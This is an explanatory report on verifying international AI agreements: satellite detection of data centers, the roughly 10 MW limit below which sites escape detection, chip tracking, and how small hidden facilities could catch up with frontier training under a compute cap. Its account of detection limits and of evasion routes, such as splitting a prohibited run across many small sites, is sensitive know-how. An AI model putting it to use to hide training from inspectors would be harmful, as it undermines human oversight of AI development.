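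According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers usually start with company announcements, news reports, permits and social media, then look for the site in satellite images. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched Amazon's in Indiana. Cooling equipment outside the buildings, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory.

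The 46% doesn't measure how well this method would find a hidden site. Epoch AI looks mainly for sites that opened in 2024 or later and will have at least about 100 MW of IT power when complete, with a lower threshold outside the United States. Most of the owners didn't try to hide these sites. Epoch AI says that sites below 100 MW are harder to find and could together have significant computing capacity. Some large buildings are also hard to assess. Amazon's standard design can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside.

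The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares satellite photographs of two large sites with what companies and officials had said about them. One was a planned 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but a photograph from April 3 showed that workers hadn't finished the foundations. The steel was only nearing completion in August.

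The other site was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, where the analyst identified substations, gas turbines, backup generators and cooling equipment. One new substation looked about as large as another that the local utility had rated at 150 MW. The utility confirmed that xAI was getting a second 150 MW. Photographs from an aircraft had shown 35 gas turbines in April 2025, when xAI's permits covered 15.

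In both cases the analyst knew where to look. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, satellite photographs work well for following construction at large known sites but poorly for finding data centers whose locations are unknown.

### From 100 MW down to 100 kW

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how the visible signs of a data center fade as it gets smaller. They allow about 1 kW for each H100-equivalent, slightly more than Colossus 2's newer chips need. The training compute in this table assumes the same 116-day run and 40% utilization as earlier examples:

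| Facility | H100-equivalents | Training compute | Visible cooling | Ordinary sites with steady loads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 100,000 | 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Extensive | Large cryptocurrency mines, smelters |
| 10 MW | 10,000 | 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital campuses |
| 1 MW | 1,000 | 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Common air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, large supermarkets |
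| 100 kW | 100 | 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Mid-size businesses with refrigeration |

The first row matches the training compute of Grok 3, and the second is about twice that of GPT-4. The last is slightly less than that of Covenant-72B, the largest of the recent training runs conducted over the internet.

A data center stops standing out from other buildings somewhere below 10 MW. At 10 MW, the facility would fit into about 2,000 square meters but need the cooling of a much larger building. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. At 1 MW, the chillers look like those on a hospital or an office block. At 100 kW, the facility fits in a 12-meter container and uses the kind of air conditioning that 43% of US commercial buildings have.

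The best test of this limit used a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centers in satellite images. It detected every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. DeepSeek-V3's training used about 3 MW, which is within the range where the program failed.

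Electricity records are a second clue, because a data center draws nearly the same power day and night while most shops and offices don't. But many other customers have steady loads. The United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, with an average capacity of 75 MW, and the world has an estimated 335–1,325 data centers above 10 MW. There are 10,000–30,000 data centers above 100 kW, along with millions of ordinary businesses of similar size. Checking electricity records against satellite images would shorten the list of possible sites, since a building that looks ordinary may use an unusual amount of power.

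Not every observer can use both methods. A government can photograph another country from orbit without permission, but it needs a utility's cooperation to see customers' records and access to airspace to fly over a site. The size limits also apply only if nobody is trying to hide the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten think even hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, though the larger ones would be hard to hide.

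Satellites detect cooling equipment, not computation, so better chips raise the amount of computing that fits below the detection limit. If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, a 10 MW site will hold about 54,000 H100-equivalents in five years, up from 10,000 today. If the whole site became a hundred times as efficient, it would hold a million, nearly as many as Colossus 2 has now. If only the processors improved, the gain would be at most 2.3-fold.

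### Following the chips instead

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking AI chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centers. They expect that developers could divide a prohibited training run among many sites. In their example, 20 sites hold 5,000 chips each, for a total of 100,000. Each site draws about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which they consider too little to reveal the site.

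They also argue that chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate. When they wrote, more than 80% of data center power went to work other than AI. Inspectors who visited every large data center would spend most of their time in irrelevant ones, and some of those would contain classified government computers. But chips come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants.

A tracking system would register each chip when it was made, follow it through packaging and shipping, and check that it stayed in a declared facility. Inspectors could start by counting chips and installing cameras. Future chips could report their locations by exchanging signals with servers in known places, since the response time limits how far a chip can be from the server. Scher and Thiergart warn that this would require better protection against tampering than existing chips have.

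Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also give satellite images a supporting role. To find undeclared clusters, they would rely mainly on records of who has held each chip, whistleblowers, staff interviews, and intelligence work. But they wrote about clusters of thousands of chips running for months, and a site with a few dozen chips has fewer employees who could report it.

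Chips already in use are the weak point. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips (78%) to a company. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to be able to trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If those chips were as fast as H100s, 1% of them would be enough for a 10 MW site.

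Producing more chips wouldn't reduce the risk from unmonitored ones. Scher and colleagues argue that this risk depends on how many unmonitored chips there are, not on their share of the world's total. An agreement that registered only new chips would therefore leave a risk from older ones, and better algorithms would increase that risk each year.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searching for sites would be the first part of enforcement to fail as the smallest dangerous facility shrank. Chip tracking has no comparable size limit because inspectors follow each chip individually, but it does need to become more accurate. MIRI's draft treaty limits each undeclared cluster to 16 H100-equivalents. With 20 million chips in total, losing one in a million could be enough for a violation if those 20 chips ended up together.

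### Chip tracking after a change of hardware

Tracking would probably still work if the same factories made a better chip. Inspectors would add it to the register, though each missing chip would then represent more computing capacity. Hardware from different factories would be harder to track.

The case for tracking depends on a narrow supply chain. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three companies make high-bandwidth memory. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives this concentration as a reason to base verification on computing hardware, because only a few companies and countries would have to take part. Many more companies could make optical or analog processors on older production lines.

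Inspectors would also need to decide what counts as an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States had to revise the definition in its export controls after the first one proved inadequate. They also worry that consumer graphics cards might one day be useful for large training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis, so their confidence in tracking doesn't extend to those chips.

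New processors might still depend on parts that inspectors can track. The optical and analog designs discussed earlier need digital memory, and if they used the same high-bandwidth memory as GPUs, a register could cover that memory instead of the processors. But any units sold before governments changed the rules would add to the stock that inspectors have to find.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that secret chip factories, if they ever became practical, would be larger and easier to find than the training sites they supplied. That is reasonable for today's advanced chips. But if ordinary factories could make the hardware, inspectors would have to both find the factory and work out which of its products were AI processors.

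### Why a small hidden facility might not matter much

A 1 MW facility has about a thousandth of the power of Amazon's New Carlisle site. As long as the leading developers keep training larger models, a model from such a facility will be well behind theirs. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the leaders to have better models available for defense. Even if their models stopped improving, the leaders would have enough chips to run far more copies than an attacker could.

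How long the defenders have can be estimated from the rates established earlier. If the power needed for a fixed capability falls 4.2-fold a year and the run takes the same time as the original, then:

**years until a run fits in 1 MW = ln(original power in MW) ÷ ln(4.2)**

| Training run | Original power | Fits in 10 MW after | Fits in 1 MW after | Fits in 1 MW if algorithms improve 2× or 10× a year |
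|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20 MW | 0.5 years | 2.1 years | 2.9 or 1.1 years |
| Grok 3 | 150 MW | 1.9 years | 3.5 years | 4.9 or 1.9 years |
| A 1 GW run | 1,000 MW | 3.2 years | 4.8 years | 6.7 or 2.6 years |

OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, so training an equally capable model should have been possible with 1 MW during 2024. This is plausible because DeepSeek trained a stronger model with about 3 MW late that year. The central estimate for when 1 MW would be enough to match Grok 3 is 2028, and for matching a 1 GW run from 2028 it is about 2033. If the power draw of frontier runs kept growing 2.2-fold a year, they would use more than 2 GW by the time 1 MW was enough to match Grok 3.

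The lag gets longer as frontier runs grow. At that growth rate, a capability that first appears a year later takes about six and a half months longer to become trainable at 1 MW. A developer that also had to repeat the research behind the model, at 4 to 10 times the compute of the final run, would need to wait another 1.0–1.6 years to do all the work in the same time and in a facility of the same size.

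If a sudden improvement in hardware made whole sites a hundred times as efficient, the lag would instead shrink from 4.8 years to 1.6 for the 1 GW run and from 3.5 years to about three months for Grok 3.

### When a head start is not enough

These years protect people only if someone uses them. Scher and colleagues accept that it may eventually be possible to secure all critical computer systems, but they expect a period when models can attack those systems before defenders have secured them. For example, a leading model can find a flaw in a hospital's software, but the hospital remains exposed until its staff install the fix.

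There may be no adequate defense against some capabilities. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein model could easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker one. A trading model loses its value once rivals have better ones, but a model that helps someone make a biological weapon would be as dangerous in 2033 as in 2028, unless governments had used the time to control materials or prepare treatments.

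Whether a small hidden facility matters depends on the type of capability and on how quickly defenses spread. If a defense takes three years to deploy, a facility 4.8 years behind the frontier would gain the capability too late to do much harm, but one 1.6 years behind would gain it before the defense was in place. If a capability needs only a small specialized model like AlphaFold, there may be no lag at all.

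A hidden facility also gives its owner little advantage if they can download an equally capable model. Scher and Thiergart note that governments might then have to monitor how models are used, which is much harder because small ones run on a laptop.

### A hidden run under a training cap

Under an international cap on training compute, legal developers might not stay ahead. MIRI's draft agreement sets the limit at 10<sup>24</sup> operations per training run. A 1 MW site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would reach that limit in 29 days and could do four times that amount in 116 days. Scher and colleagues say the two main threats to the agreement are secret projects by member governments and countries that refuse to join.

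Breaking the cap wouldn't immediately put such a project at the frontier, because the draft lets people keep using existing models. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, 125 times what the 1 MW site could do in 116 days. If its chips stayed the same and algorithms improved threefold a year, the site would need about 4.4 years to catch up with Grok 4. A 10 MW site would need 2.3 years, and a 100 MW site could nearly match Grok 4's training compute in its first 116 days.

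The draft's ban on research into better algorithms is meant to slow this catching up. If the ban worked completely, a 1 MW site would stay far behind the models that defenders already had, and inspectors could concentrate on finding larger sites. If secret research continued at the old pace, inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller facilities, even if chips didn't improve.
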